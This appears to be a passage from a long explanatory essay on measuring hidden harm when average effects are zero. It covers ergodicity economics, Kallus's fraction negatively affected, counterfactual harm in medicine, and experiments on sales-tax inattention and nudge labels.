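Economists including Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, have disputed that this overturns their theory. Expected utility theory never required people to maximize expected money. Economists already have a standard reason for refusing the gamble, risk aversion, as Collins explains in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, each round changes expected utility by ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.05, so a person should refuse even a single round. Peters and Gell-Mann's rule gives the same answer, and they acknowledge that logarithmic utility corresponds to growth when gains and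 losses multiply.

The theories differ over why people are cautious and whether the same person should be equally cautious in every situation. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) compared choices between gambles that added to wealth and gambles that multiplied it. People were more risk-averse when the gambles multiplied wealth, and their risk aversion was close to the level that maximizes growth. That shift is hard to explain with a single fixed utility function. But maximizing long-run growth is a poor guide for someone who will gamble only once, and it leaves little room for two people in the same situation to reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk.

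Whichever theory is right, errors that compound can harm a client even if they average to zero in percentages. A gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% leaves the client 4% poorer, so an investment program with such errors is not unbiased in any useful sense. The same is true of a program that alternately makes 50% and loses 40% of a client's savings, because each gain and loss together leave the client 10% poorer.

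### When pooling restores the argument

Players in Peters's game can improve their long-run results by sharing their wealth, even though the odds of each coin toss stay the same. If two people split their combined wealth equally after every round, their long-run loss falls from about 5% a round to 0.2%. Three people who do this gain about 1.6% a round, and 1,000 gain almost the full 5%.

Samuelson gives the same explanation for insurance. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. Its owners become safer when more owners divide the risk, because each then bears a smaller part of it. Samuelson's colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2 instead of 100 bets at the original stakes.

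Under policy B, adding more users does not spread any individual's risk across the group. But suppose everyone agrees before the toss that winners will pay 10 into a fund and losers will draw 10 from it. If 484 users win and 516 lose, the fund is 320 short, and each person pays 0.32 to cover the gap. The agreement gives each user a thousandth of the total, which is worth −0.18 to them with *r*(*p*) = *p*², so the company's figure now applies to each individual as well.

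The fund can't help with policy C, because on tails everyone has a claim and nobody can pay. An outside insurer could cover the loss if it had 10,000 in reserve, but it would need to insure many other risks that were unlikely to cause losses on the same day.

Winners must also compensate losers in practice, whereas cost-benefit analysis often asks only whether they could. Money must be able to make up for the loss, which it may not do for a missed diagnosis. People must join before they know whether they will gain or lose. If the company's errors persist, the 500 users who regularly gain will soon leave a voluntary fund.

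Compensating people from the fund is also harder when the errors come from human modeling, because it requires knowing who lost. A billing system has records of who paid too much, but an assistant that misjudges what a user wants usually has no record of the error. If it could identify the error well enough to compensate the user, it could often correct the error instead.

A company can sometimes divide the risk without moving any money. It might make 100 independent guesses about a user, with stakes of 0.1 points each, instead of one guess that could leave them 10 points better or worse off. The user's total would then typically be about 1 point from zero. This is possible for recommendations and reminders, but not for a single decision about a mortgage.

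## Measuring harm when the average effect is zero

A company that wanted to compensate the users it had misjudged would first have to find them, and an A/B test, the usual test of a new product, can't identify them. The company shows version A to a random half of its users and version B to the rest, then compares the averages. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) imagines a test in which 50% of the users in each group click, so the average effect of replacing A with B is zero. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of all users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

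### The missing outcome

Statisticians give each person two potential outcomes. *Y*(0) is what would happen to a user under the current version, and *Y*(1) is what would happen under the new one. Here each is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not, and a click stands for a good result. The table shows three ways 1,000 users could produce the same test results.

| | Click under both | Click only under A | Click only under B | Click under neither |
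|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody affected | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Half affected | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Everybody affected | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

In every row, 500 users click under A and 500 click under B. A bigger test would estimate those two totals more precisely, but it wouldn't show which row is true. Each user sees only one version at a time, so one of the two outcomes is always unobserved. Researchers call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

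An assistant can try both versions on the same person, just as it can collect repeated ratings, but this works only if using the first version doesn't change how the person responds to the second. It doesn't work for job counselling, for example, because nobody can do the same job search both with and without a counsellor.

Comparing the whole spread of outcomes instead of the averages can also hide harm to individuals, as Kallus points out in a companion paper, *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022). Suppose four users would rate version A at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and version B, in the same order, at 4.1, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. B's ratings are higher at every rank, from the lowest (1.1 instead of 1) to the highest (4.1 instead of 4). Yet three of the four users would rate B 0.9 lower than A.

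### The fraction negatively affected

Kallus's measure of this hidden harm is the fraction negatively affected (FNA), the share of people who would have had the good outcome without the change and have the bad one with it:

FNA = P(*Y*(0) = 1 and *Y*(1) = 0)

The average effect is the share of people who gain minus the share who lose. If the average is zero, the two shares are equal, but they could both be small or large.

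A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its exact value. Kallus proves that the FNA is identifiable only if, in almost every group of users who look alike in the data, at least one of the two versions produces the same outcome for everyone. For example, if all the users in a group click under A, then any who don't click under B are worse off under B. Real users are rarely so predictable, so a company can usually only find a range for the FNA.

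Write *X* for what the company knows about a user, and μ₀(*X*) and μ₁(*X*) for the shares of such users who click under A and under B. The range runs between

lowest FNA = E[max(μ₀(*X*) − μ₁(*X*), 0)]

highest FNA = E[min(μ₀(*X*), 1 − μ₁(*X*))]

If fewer people in a group click under B than under A, the number who lose is at least the difference. It is at most the number who click under A or the number who don't click under B, whichever is smaller. These bounds are sharp, meaning that any value between them fits the data, so narrowing them requires more information or another assumption.

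With no information about users, the bounds in Kallus's example are 0% and 50%. Now suppose the company knows which users are new.

| | Click under A | Click under B | Fewest who lose | Most who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 new users | 450 | 300 | 150 | 200 |
| 500 long-standing users | 50 | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 150 | 250 |

The average effect is still zero, but the company now knows that replacing A with B would hurt between 15% and 25% of its users. In Kallus's simulation with seven user characteristics, the range narrowed from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the characteristics became better predictors of clicks.

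The obvious response to the table is to give A to new users and B to long-standing ones. Clicks then rise from 500 to 650. According to the bounds, between 0 and 100 users would have clicked only if they had been given the other version. Kallus shows that the lower bound is always zero when each group gets the version that suits it better on average. An A/B test therefore can never prove that a system personalized this way is giving anyone the wrong version.

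This is because the lower bound counts a group only if the group loses on average, so losses offset by gains among similar-looking people aren't counted. The method improves on a simple comparison of subgroups by adding up the losses over any number of groups without requiring an analyst to choose them beforehand. It is also conservative, since in a randomized experiment a poor estimate of which groups lose tends to make the lower bound too low rather than too high.

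### French job seekers

Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment on unemployed people. In *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*, Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014) compared the standard service with intensive counselling from either the public employment agency or private firms. Their 2012 working paper of the same title reported that counselling raised the rate at which people left unemployment for a job by 15% to 35%. Across everyone assigned to them, the effects of the public and private programmes were not statistically different. But more people enrolled in the private programme, which implied that the public programme had about twice the effect per participant.

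Moving every job seeker from private to public counselling would slightly increase the average chance of finding a job within six months, so a policymaker might well approve, especially if the change also saved money. Without information about the job seekers, the lower bound on the share harmed is zero. When Kallus used characteristics recorded before the experiment, the lower bound and its entire confidence interval were above zero. The same was true for a move from the standard service to either kind of counselling, although counselling helped on average.

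Some people who would have found work under the old arrangement would therefore have stayed unemployed under the new one. The recorded characteristics were enough to show this even though they weren't very good predictors. In the companion paper, Kallus measured the average effect on the worst-affected part of the population (the CVaR) and concluded that the new arrangement harmed a substantial group while producing a small average benefit. Neither analysis can identify any particular person who would be worse off.

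### Assuming more about the missing outcome

Kallus's lower bound is zero for a group that gains on average, however many of its members lose. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*. A drug saves 80% of the patients in one group and kills the other 20%. In another group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the remaining 40%. The average effect is 60 percentage points in both. If half of those unaffected patients would survive anyway, then survival in each group is 20% without the drug and 80% with it, so researchers could not use a trial to tell the groups apart.

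Wu and colleagues narrow the range by assuming something about the correlation, ρ, between a patient's two potential outcomes. A high correlation means that patients who would survive without the drug are mostly the same ones who would survive with it. Among patients who look alike,

FNA = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ√(μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁))

If the drug raises survival from 25% to 50%, the share of all patients who die with the drug but would have lived without it is (1 − √3 ρ)/8, where ρ is the correlation between a patient's survival with and without the drug. This share is 12.5% if the correlation is zero and 6% if it is 0.3. A doctor who is confident that the correlation is no higher than 0.3 must therefore conclude that the drug kills at least 6% of patients, even though it doubles the survival rate.

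Harm can be certain even when the average effect is positive. Wu and colleagues call this paradoxical, but it is less so given the assumption behind it. The FNA falls to zero at a correlation of 0.577, the highest these survival rates allow, so anyone who rules out that correlation has already assumed that the drug kills somebody, and the formula only gives the number. A safer assumption is that the correlation isn't negative, because healthier patients tend to do better with or without treatment. In this example, this halves the highest possible FNA, from 25% to 12.5%, but leaves the lowest at zero.

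Evidence about how a treatment works can support a limit on the correlation. Wu and colleagues discuss Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, 31% of the control group died within 28 days, and mortality was 6 percentage points lower among those who got the drug. US regulators approved it in 2001, amid controversy over an analysis that found 1.5 percentage points more serious bleeding. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after further evidence. By the formula, the drug killed some patients unless the correlation was at its maximum of about 0.86. At a correlation of 0.5, it would have killed about 7% of patients and saved about 13%. Bleeding is a plausible way for the drug to kill someone who would otherwise have recovered, which is a reason to doubt that the correlation was at its maximum, though it doesn't establish the actual value.

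### Counterfactual harm

The FNA describes how many people lose. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, want automated systems to take such losses into account when they choose what to do. They start from a common philosophical account on which an action harms someone if the person would have been better off without it. For each possible case, they compare a person's utility under the action with their utility under a default, such as no treatment. The expected harm is

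*h* = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(action))]

and the expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Unlike the FNA, this takes account of how much each person loses.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Lives saved | Deaths caused | Survivors |
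|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | – | 500 |
| Treatment 1 | 300 | 0 | 800 |
| Treatment 2 | 400 | 100 | 800 |

Treatment 2 kills 200 patients, of whom 100 would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. A system that maximizes expected utility has no reason to, because

E[*U*(action)] − E[*U*(default)] = expected benefit − expected harm

Adding 100 lives saved and 100 deaths caused doesn't change the right-hand side. This is the cancellation defence applied to deaths instead of errors. It applies to any utility function that depends only on actions and outcomes, because the cause of a death doesn't affect the function's value.

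Richens and colleagues propose replacing utility with a harm-penalized utility:

*V* = *U* − λ*h*

where λ is the weight on harm. If λ is zero, this is ordinary expected utility. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. In general, the system will accept one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade. It enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large. The penalty counts the market's variance as an effect of the assistant's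 actions, although Alice had accepted that variance before the assistant was involved. An assistant that penalizes harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, never lowers her expected return.

But the penalty has to be large to protect her. Multiplying the investment by 20 raises the expected return by $1,900 and causes an expected harm of about $158, so the assistant will choose the safe trade only if λ is above about 12. With λ at 10, it will still take the gamble, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss.

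Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any fixed scoring of actions and outcomes can fail when circumstances change. Even if the developer retrains the system, the best-scoring policy can cause more harm than an alternative that is at least as good for the user on average. For example, a developer could try the simpler approach of giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower score than deaths after treatment 1. But the right penalty for a death after treatment 2 depends on how many of the patients who die after it would otherwise have lived, and that can change while the score stays fixed.

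### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method on aripiprazole, using a statistical model of how the dose affects symptoms. The model came from a meta-analysis of randomized trials. They defined utility as the reduction in symptom severity and used a dose of zero as the default.

The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ, the weight on harm, set at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. The justification for such a large weight is that medical treatments must have a high ratio of benefit to harm. Lowering the dose enough to reduce the average effect by 0.2% halved the expected harm, and a 2% reduction in the effect cut the harm by 90%.

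The exchange is so favourable because the average effect barely changes near its best point, like the losses in Akerlof and Yellen's argument, while the harm changes much faster. A developer who tunes a system to maximise its average score may be accepting a lot of harm for very little gain.

However, trials can't confirm the harm figures. No patient took both the full dose and a dose of zero in the same circumstances, so the comparison comes from the model. The model assumes that the random part of a patient's outcome would be the same at any dose. If that part changed with the dose, the harm could be quite different even with the same trial averages.

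### The case for judging harm by expected utility

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, defend a different definition, under which a treatment is harmful if the patient's expected utility is lower with it than without it, given the relevant facts the doctor has about the patient. They call this interventionist harm, because an experiment that intervenes can measure it. By this definition, treatment 2 does no harm compared with no treatment or with treatment 1, and the change from A to B does no harm if the company knows nothing about its users.

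Part of the argument comes from medical ethics, which requires doctors to take due care. If trials find two treatments equally good on average, a doctor who prescribes either one has taken due care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. So if "first, do no harm" means taking due care, it can't also forbid every treatment that leaves somebody worse off.

They also question the extra weight on harm. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. Valuing the first decision more highly implies that killing a patient with treatment is worse than letting one die without it. Many people believe this, but it is a moral position that needs its own defence.

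Their practical argument is that a randomized trial measures expected utility directly but generally gives only bounds on counterfactual harm, so two doctors with the same unlimited data and the same values could disagree about which treatment is less harmful.

These are good reasons for a doctor to use expected utility when choosing for one patient. But the definition in effect measures harm ex ante, and it is less satisfactory for a company reviewing a change that affects a million users, some of whom will certainly lose. Whether a change counts as harmful also depends on what the decision-maker has measured. In the table of new and long-standing users, replacing A with B harms the new users, in the interventionist sense, only if the company records who is new. Otherwise it harms no one, so a company could reduce the harm it does under this definition by learning less about its users.

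### Three treatments for tuberculosis

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue against the counterfactual view using a hypothetical choice among three ways of treating latent tuberculosis (TB). They rank six outcomes and score them from 1 to 6.

| Score | Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
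| 2 | TB that resists strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | TB that resists weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4 | Latent TB | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Each of the three options has an expected score of 3.5. The expected score for no treatment is (1 + 5 × 4)/6. Someone who chooses by expected score is therefore indifferent between the three.

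Of 600 patients, between 300 and 400 do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and the other 200 to 300 do worse. The 300 who score 5 on the drug all gain, because no outcome without treatment scores that high. The 100 who would die untreated also gain, whatever result they get from the drug. The total depends on how many patients are in both groups, which could be anywhere from none to all 100.

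When weak antibiotics replace strong ones, between 300 and 400 patients again gain and 200 to 300 lose. The 300 who would have scored 2 all gain, and so do the 100 who now score 6.

The last comparison is between weak antibiotics and no treatment. Only the 100 patients who score 6 and the 100 who would otherwise have died do better on weak antibiotics. These groups may overlap, so between 100 and 200 patients gain. The other 400 to 500 get resistant TB instead of latent TB.

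If a hospital adopted any new treatment that helped at least as many patients as it hurt, it would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment. This cycle occurs even if the outcomes under different treatments are independent. In that case, 58% of patients gain from each of the first two changes and 69% from the last.

The example is a serious objection to ranking several options by comparing them in pairs and counting winners and losers. Sawant and Stensrud point out that such a count gives the same weight to a patient saved from death and a patient spared some nausea. The example does not undermine the FNA as a description of a single change. The circle also cannot arise when there are only two possible outcomes, such as having a job or not, and gains and losses count equally.

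Richens and colleagues' rule also avoids the circle. If the hospital always treats its current practice as the default and switches only when the alternative has a higher harm-penalized utility, each switch must raise expected utility by more than λ times the expected harm. A series of switches can therefore never lead the hospital back to the practice it started with.

The rule has the opposite problem, as it keeps the hospital stuck with whichever treatment it started with. All three options have the same expected score, so the hospital will reject every switch. A clinic that began with strong antibiotics and one that began with none would each conclude that the other's practice was harmful. The verdict then depends on the default, which is often unclear for an assistant or a recommender. It could be last year's version, a competitor's product or no system at all.

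Expected utility also has a weakness here, because the scores of 1 to 6 are arbitrary. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best, weak antibiotics are second and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that the values can be chosen to produce any order.

### Replies from 2026

Two papers from 2026 address these criticisms. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows for more than two treatments and defines a harm value, the average size of the loss, alongside the harm rate. The harm value would distinguish death from nausea, although the paper's main analysis still uses the harm rate.

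Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply more directly in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that a decision-maker who cares about what would have happened can satisfy all the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, as long as the preferences apply to complete descriptions of both the actual outcome and the outcomes under every alternative. Intransitivity can appear when someone reduces these preferences to comparisons between pairs of treatments, because the standard of comparison then changes with the pair. In the tuberculosis example, the harm done by strong antibiotics is measured against no treatment in one comparison and against weak antibiotics in another.

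Koch and colleagues also answer an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. A player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun with a 1/6 chance of killing and one with a 1/7 chance. Suppose the player assigns a full point to being saved by choosing the 1/6 gun when the other would have killed, and half a point to the reverse. If the guns' outcomes are independent, choosing the 1/6 gun earns an average of 5/6 × 1/7, or about 0.12 points, and choosing the 1/7 gun earns half of 1/6 × 6/7, or about 0.07. This scoring leads to the absurd result that the player picks the more dangerous gun.

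They reply that giving harm extra weight can make sense in another case with the same numbers. Suppose 83% of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge released them before trial, and 86% would if the judge imposed cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm by coercion than to fail to prevent a crime could reasonably choose release. The reply is persuasive because release, unlike either gun, is a natural default. But it also implies that the axioms can't determine when harm should get extra weight.

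Consistency does not make the harm measurable either. Koch and colleagues note that a trial can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. A rule that deducts two points for each patient a drug kills, adds one for each patient it saves and ignores everyone else is not additive. Its expected value depends on how many deaths and rescues cancel out in the trial's average, so even a perfect trial can usually give only a range for it.

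## Experiments on consumers whose mistakes differ

When each person in a trial gets only one version of a product, the averages can't show how differently people react. Economists have partly overcome this by having the same people choose twice. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, did this with sales tax, which American shops usually leave out of the shelf price and add at the till. Many shoppers give the tax too little weight. Earlier studies had estimated the average mistake, and policy analysts often assumed that everyone's mistake was that size.

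### The weight on a tax

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones describe each shopper by a weight, θ, which is the fraction of the tax that the shopper takes into account. A shopper who values a bottle of detergent at *v* buys it if

*v* ≥ *p* + θ*t*

where *p* is the price on the tag and *t* is the tax. A weight of 1 is accurate, a weight of 0 means ignoring the tax, and a weight of 2 means reacting as if the tax were twice its real size. A researcher can calculate the weight from the highest tag price a shopper would accept with and without the tax. If a tax of 40 cents lowers that price by 10 cents, θ is 0.25.

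Economists don't count the tax payment itself as a loss to society, because the government can spend the money. The efficiency cost is the value lost when the tax prevents purchases that were worth more to the buyer than the product cost to supply. For a small tax and a fixed producer price, it is

efficiency cost ≈ ½ × demand slope × *t*² × (mean weight² + variance of weight)

where the demand slope is the number of sales lost per unit of price. The variance appears because the cost rises with the square of θ. Doubling a group's weight doubles the number of purchases it gives up, and also doubles the average value lost on each. This is Jensen's inequality at work in a market.

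Suppose 1,000 shoppers value the detergent at amounts spread evenly between $5 and $6. The price is $5 and the tax is 20 cents.

| Weights on the tax | Sales lost | Average value lost per sale | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 1 | 200 | 10 cents | $20 |
| Half 0, half 2 | 200 | 20 cents | $40 |
| Everyone 0.25 | 50 | 2.5 cents | $1.25 |
| A quarter 1, the rest 0 | 50 | 10 cents | $5 |

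Shoppers in the second row are right on average, but the tax costs twice as much as it does with accurate shoppers. Among the shoppers who ignore the tax, 100 buy detergent for more than it is worth to them and lose an average of 10 cents each. Among those who react as if the tax were twice as large, 100 pass up detergent that would have left them an average of 10 cents better off. The two kinds of mistake cancel in total sales, but the losses add up to the extra $20.

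The last two rows use an example from the paper, in which the mean weight is 0.25. An analyst who assumed that shoppers were accurate would see 50 lost sales in either row and estimate a cost of $5. If every shopper has a weight of 0.25, this estimate is four times too high. If a quarter of shoppers count the whole tax and the rest ignore it, the estimate is correct. Knowing only that people underreact by three-quarters on average is therefore not enough to decide whether to cut the estimate by three-quarters or leave it alone.

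### Goods that go to the wrong people

When shoppers make different mistakes about a tax, value is lost because goods can go to people who want them less. Suppose detergent costs $5 before a 20-cent tax. One shopper values it at $5.15 and counts the whole tax, while another values it at $5.05 and ignores the tax. Only the second shopper buys it. If both had counted half of the tax, only the first would have bought it. One bottle is sold in either case, but the value lost is 15 cents with varied mistakes and 5 cents with identical ones. Economists call the extra 10-cent loss misallocation.

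Misallocation matters most when supply is fixed. If only 500 bottles exist, the price adjusts until all 500 sell. When everyone makes the same mistake about the tax, the bottles still go to the 500 people who value them most, and the tax has no efficiency cost. When mistakes vary, some bottles go to inattentive people who value them less, so the variance causes the entire efficiency cost.

This could not be seen in a shop's sales records, because the first two rows of the table have the same lost sales and tax revenue. Comparing how demand responds to a small tax and to a change in price gives the mean weight, but Taubinsky and Rees-Jones prove that even knowing demand at every price and tax rate is not enough to determine the variance. The fraction negatively affected is hard to measure for a similar reason.

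(The formula assumes that the product is cheap relative to a shopper's income. Someone who overlooks the tax on a car may also run short of money afterwards, which is a further cost.)

### The shopping experiment

To measure the variance, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones ran an online experiment and analysed the choices of 2,998 people, who roughly matched American adults in age, sex and income. Each person stated the highest tag price at which they would buy each of 20 household products. In the first round, about a third faced no tax, a third faced their city's sales tax, and a third faced triple that tax. In the second round, everyone priced the same products without tax. About one participant in four received $20 to spend, and one of their 40 answers determined whether they bought a product, so it was in participants' interest to answer honestly.

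The average weight was 0.25 at the usual tax and just under 0.5 at the triple tax. Ignorance of the tax rate explains little of this underweighting, because 85% of participants could state their local rate to within one percentage point. They apparently knew the tax but neglected to apply it.

The group that never faced a tax lowered its prices by an average of 42 cents between rounds. This drift was about as large as the ordinary tax on these products, so the estimates depend on correcting for it properly. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones assumed that the other groups' prices would have drifted in the same way.

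Answers were too erratic to give a reliable weight for each person, so the researchers instead asked the taxed participants whether they would have chosen higher prices in the first round if there had been no tax. At the usual tax rate, 6% said yes, and their choices implied an average weight of 1.10. Another 56% said "maybe a little", with an average weight of 0.44. The remaining 38% said no, and their average weight was −0.17, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

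Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimated from the differences between these groups that the variance was at least 0.132. This figure is a minimum because people who gave the same answer also differ from each other. The square of the mean is 0.0625, so including this minimum variance raises the efficiency cost by just over 200%. At the triple tax, the increase is at least 40%, which is smaller mainly because the mean weight is higher.

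The 200% figure is less certain than "at least" suggests. The confidence interval for the minimum variance extends down to about 0.05, which would make the increase about 80%. The figure also depends on a negative average weight for the people who said no, and the theory doesn't allow weights below zero. If their true average were zero, a simple calculation from the three groups would give a variance of about 0.08 and an increase of just under 90%. Differences between shoppers would still account for almost half of the efficiency cost.

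Mistakes also changed with the size of the tax. An analyst who expected the average weight to stay at 0.25 after the tax tripled would underestimate the added efficiency cost by a factor of more than four, even without counting differences between people. This is because the higher tax makes shoppers notice the part of the original tax they had ignored, as well as the increase.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones caution against applying their estimates elsewhere. Naming a maximum price may involve different psychology from deciding whether to buy, and people who join online panels may be unusual in ways that age and income don't capture. The main analysis also leaves out the 29% of participants who misunderstood which tax applied. Including them lowers the average weights to about 0.11 and 0.29. The researchers argue that their sample is still good evidence that shoppers differ, since any differences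 within part of the population are also differences within the whole.

### Whole-dollar prices

The experiment treats the price a shopper names without tax as the product's true value to that shopper. Patel (2026) reanalyses the data in *Left-Digit Bias* and questions this assumption for people who named whole-dollar prices. Left-digit bias is the tendency of demand to drop sharply when a price rises to a whole dollar, for example from $4.99 to $5.

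Patel's explanation is that some people won't consider a product whose tag price reaches a whole-dollar limit, even if the product is worth more to them. Suppose a shopper values the detergent at $5.40 but ignores anything with a tag of $5 or more. Without tax, the highest price they will name is $5. With a 10% tax, it is $4.91, because $4.91 plus tax comes to $5.40. The named price falls by only 9 cents, but it would have to fall by about 45 cents from $5 to fully reflect the tax. The shopper therefore seems to have a weight of about 0.2, despite calculating the tax correctly.

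If a shop charges $4.95, the tax prevents this purchase. By the original method, the lost value is 5 cents, the difference between the shop's price and the $5 the shopper named. On Patel's account, the loss is 45 cents, because the detergent was worth $5.40 to the shopper. A weak reaction to a tax can therefore hide a large loss even for a single shopper.

In the group that never faced a tax, about 13% of answers were whole-dollar prices from $2 to $14. In the taxed groups, these answers implied average weights of 0.27 at the usual tax and 0.38 at the triple tax. For a product priced at $3.99 with a 10% tax, Patel estimates that the efficiency cost for these shoppers is 11 to 16 times what the original method implies. That is still only roughly 1 cent per whole-dollar answer, compared with less than a tenth of a cent under the original method. At $3.95 with a 6% tax, the cost could be anywhere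 from the same as under that method to nearly three times as large.

Some whole-dollar answers may not reflect a firm limit. In the group that never faced a tax, only a third of the whole-dollar answers in the second round matched the same person's first-round answer for the same product. People who round their answers would also produce clusters at whole dollars. The triple tax moved some answers from one whole dollar to a lower one, which Patel's model can't explain as a change in what people would really pay.

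The reanalysis barely changes the average weights for the other answers, so the evidence of underreaction remains. It mainly challenges the standard used to measure mistakes. Researchers have to decide which of a person's choices reveals what that person wants before they can measure a mistake, and a different decision can change the estimated loss by a factor of ten. Anyone who infers tastes from purchases or clicks faces the same problem.

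### Labels that move the average

A government may try to correct shoppers' mistakes by giving them information. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, studied fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. Such labels are nudges, meaning measures that change behaviour without directly changing prices or the available options. Researchers often call a nudge successful if it moves average behaviour in the intended direction.

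Their working paper of the same title (2022) gives the example of a drinks market with two kinds of customer. "Inattentives" don't think about their health and drink too much, while "health nuts" already drink the right amount. The inattentives ignore a warning label, but the health nuts overreact to it and drink too little. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, the inattentives overvalue a drink by $1, and the label makes the health nuts undervalue it by $1. The label then reduces the average error from 50 cents to zero, but it doubles the average squared error, which determines the loss when producer prices are fixed, from 0.5 to 1.

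The reverse can also happen. Suppose two-thirds of customers overvalue a drink by $1 and the other third undervalue it by $1. If a label halves the first error and eliminates the second, the effects cancel and average demand doesn't change, even though every customer makes a better choice. Researchers who looked only at average consumption would conclude that the label had failed.

A label's effect on welfare therefore depends on how far it moves the average, how much its effects vary, and whether it most affects the people who make the largest mistakes. To measure all three, Allcott and colleagues needed to estimate each person's mistake and reaction to the label.

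In the car experiment, 1,267 people chose between hypothetical leases on a sedan that gets 23 miles per gallon and similar sedans that get 30. Participants had already said how much they drove, what they paid for fuel and how much they would pay for each car if fuel were free. From these answers, the researchers calculated how much more or less the 23-mpg sedan should be worth to each person than each alternative. They paid participants more for choices that matched these values. Participants first chose without labels, then chose again with one of four labels or, in the control group, with no label.

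In the drinks experiment, 2,619 people chose between 12-packs of sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives, before and after seeing one of three labels. A control group saw no label. About a fifth of participants received a pack they had chosen. Here the researchers could not observe the right choice directly, so they estimated each person's mistake from a nutrition quiz and a question about whether the person drank too many sugary drinks. They used earlier research to convert the answers into dollars.

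The distortion in the table below is the amount by which people overvalue the more harmful product, plus the harm that buying it does to others. Total welfare is the sum of the gains and losses of buyers, producers and the government.

| | Fuel-economy labels, per car per year | Drink labels, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average distortion before the label | $185 | $3.78 |
| Average effect on what people would pay | −$59 | −$0.43 |
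| Standard deviation of the effect | $174 | $0.86 |
| Change in total welfare | −$0.07 | +$0.11 |
| Change if the label had affected everyone equally | +$4.36 | +$0.18 |
| Change if a tax already corrected the average distortion | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

Both kinds of label moved average demand as intended, but the spread of the effects across people was two to three times their average size. For cars, the effects had no clear relationship to people's mistakes, and the estimated welfare loss from the variation slightly exceeded the gain from moving the average. The drink labels had somewhat less effect on people with larger estimated mistakes, but they still raised welfare overall because the average distortion was so large that even a small reduction was valuable.

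The last row covers the case where a tax already corrects the average error. Suppose everyone overvalues a drink by $1 and a $1 tax corrects this exactly. A label then stops half of the customers from overvaluing the drink, so the tax is now $1 too high for them. If the government lowers the tax to 50 cents, the average error is zero again, but half of the customers buy as if they overvalued the drink by 50 cents, and the other half as if they undervalued it by 50 cents. The market therefore works less well than it did before the label.

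The car results are too uncertain to show that the labels did harm. The standard error of the relationship between people's mistakes and their reactions creates an uncertainty of about $13 in the welfare change, far larger than either −$0.07 or −$4.43. Allcott and colleagues also excluded 822 of the 2,089 eligible participants for giving some of the most extreme answers, mostly to improve precision. The drinks estimates have less statistical uncertainty, but they depend on converting a quiz score and the answer to one question about self-control into a dollar value for each person's mistake.

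### Comparing one label with another

An average can also mislead someone choosing between labels. A graphic warning about sugary drinks lowered what people would pay by more than an enlarged nutrition label did. But it had the smallest effect on people who said they "definitely" drank more sugary drinks than they should, about a third of its effect on everybody else. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the nutrition label did more for total welfare, although most of the differences between individual labels were within the margin of error.

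In answer to hypothetical questions, participants were willing to pay an average of about $2 to have the nutrition label on a 12-pack and about $1 to avoid the graphic label. The welfare figures exclude these preferences, and including them would favour the nutrition label even more.

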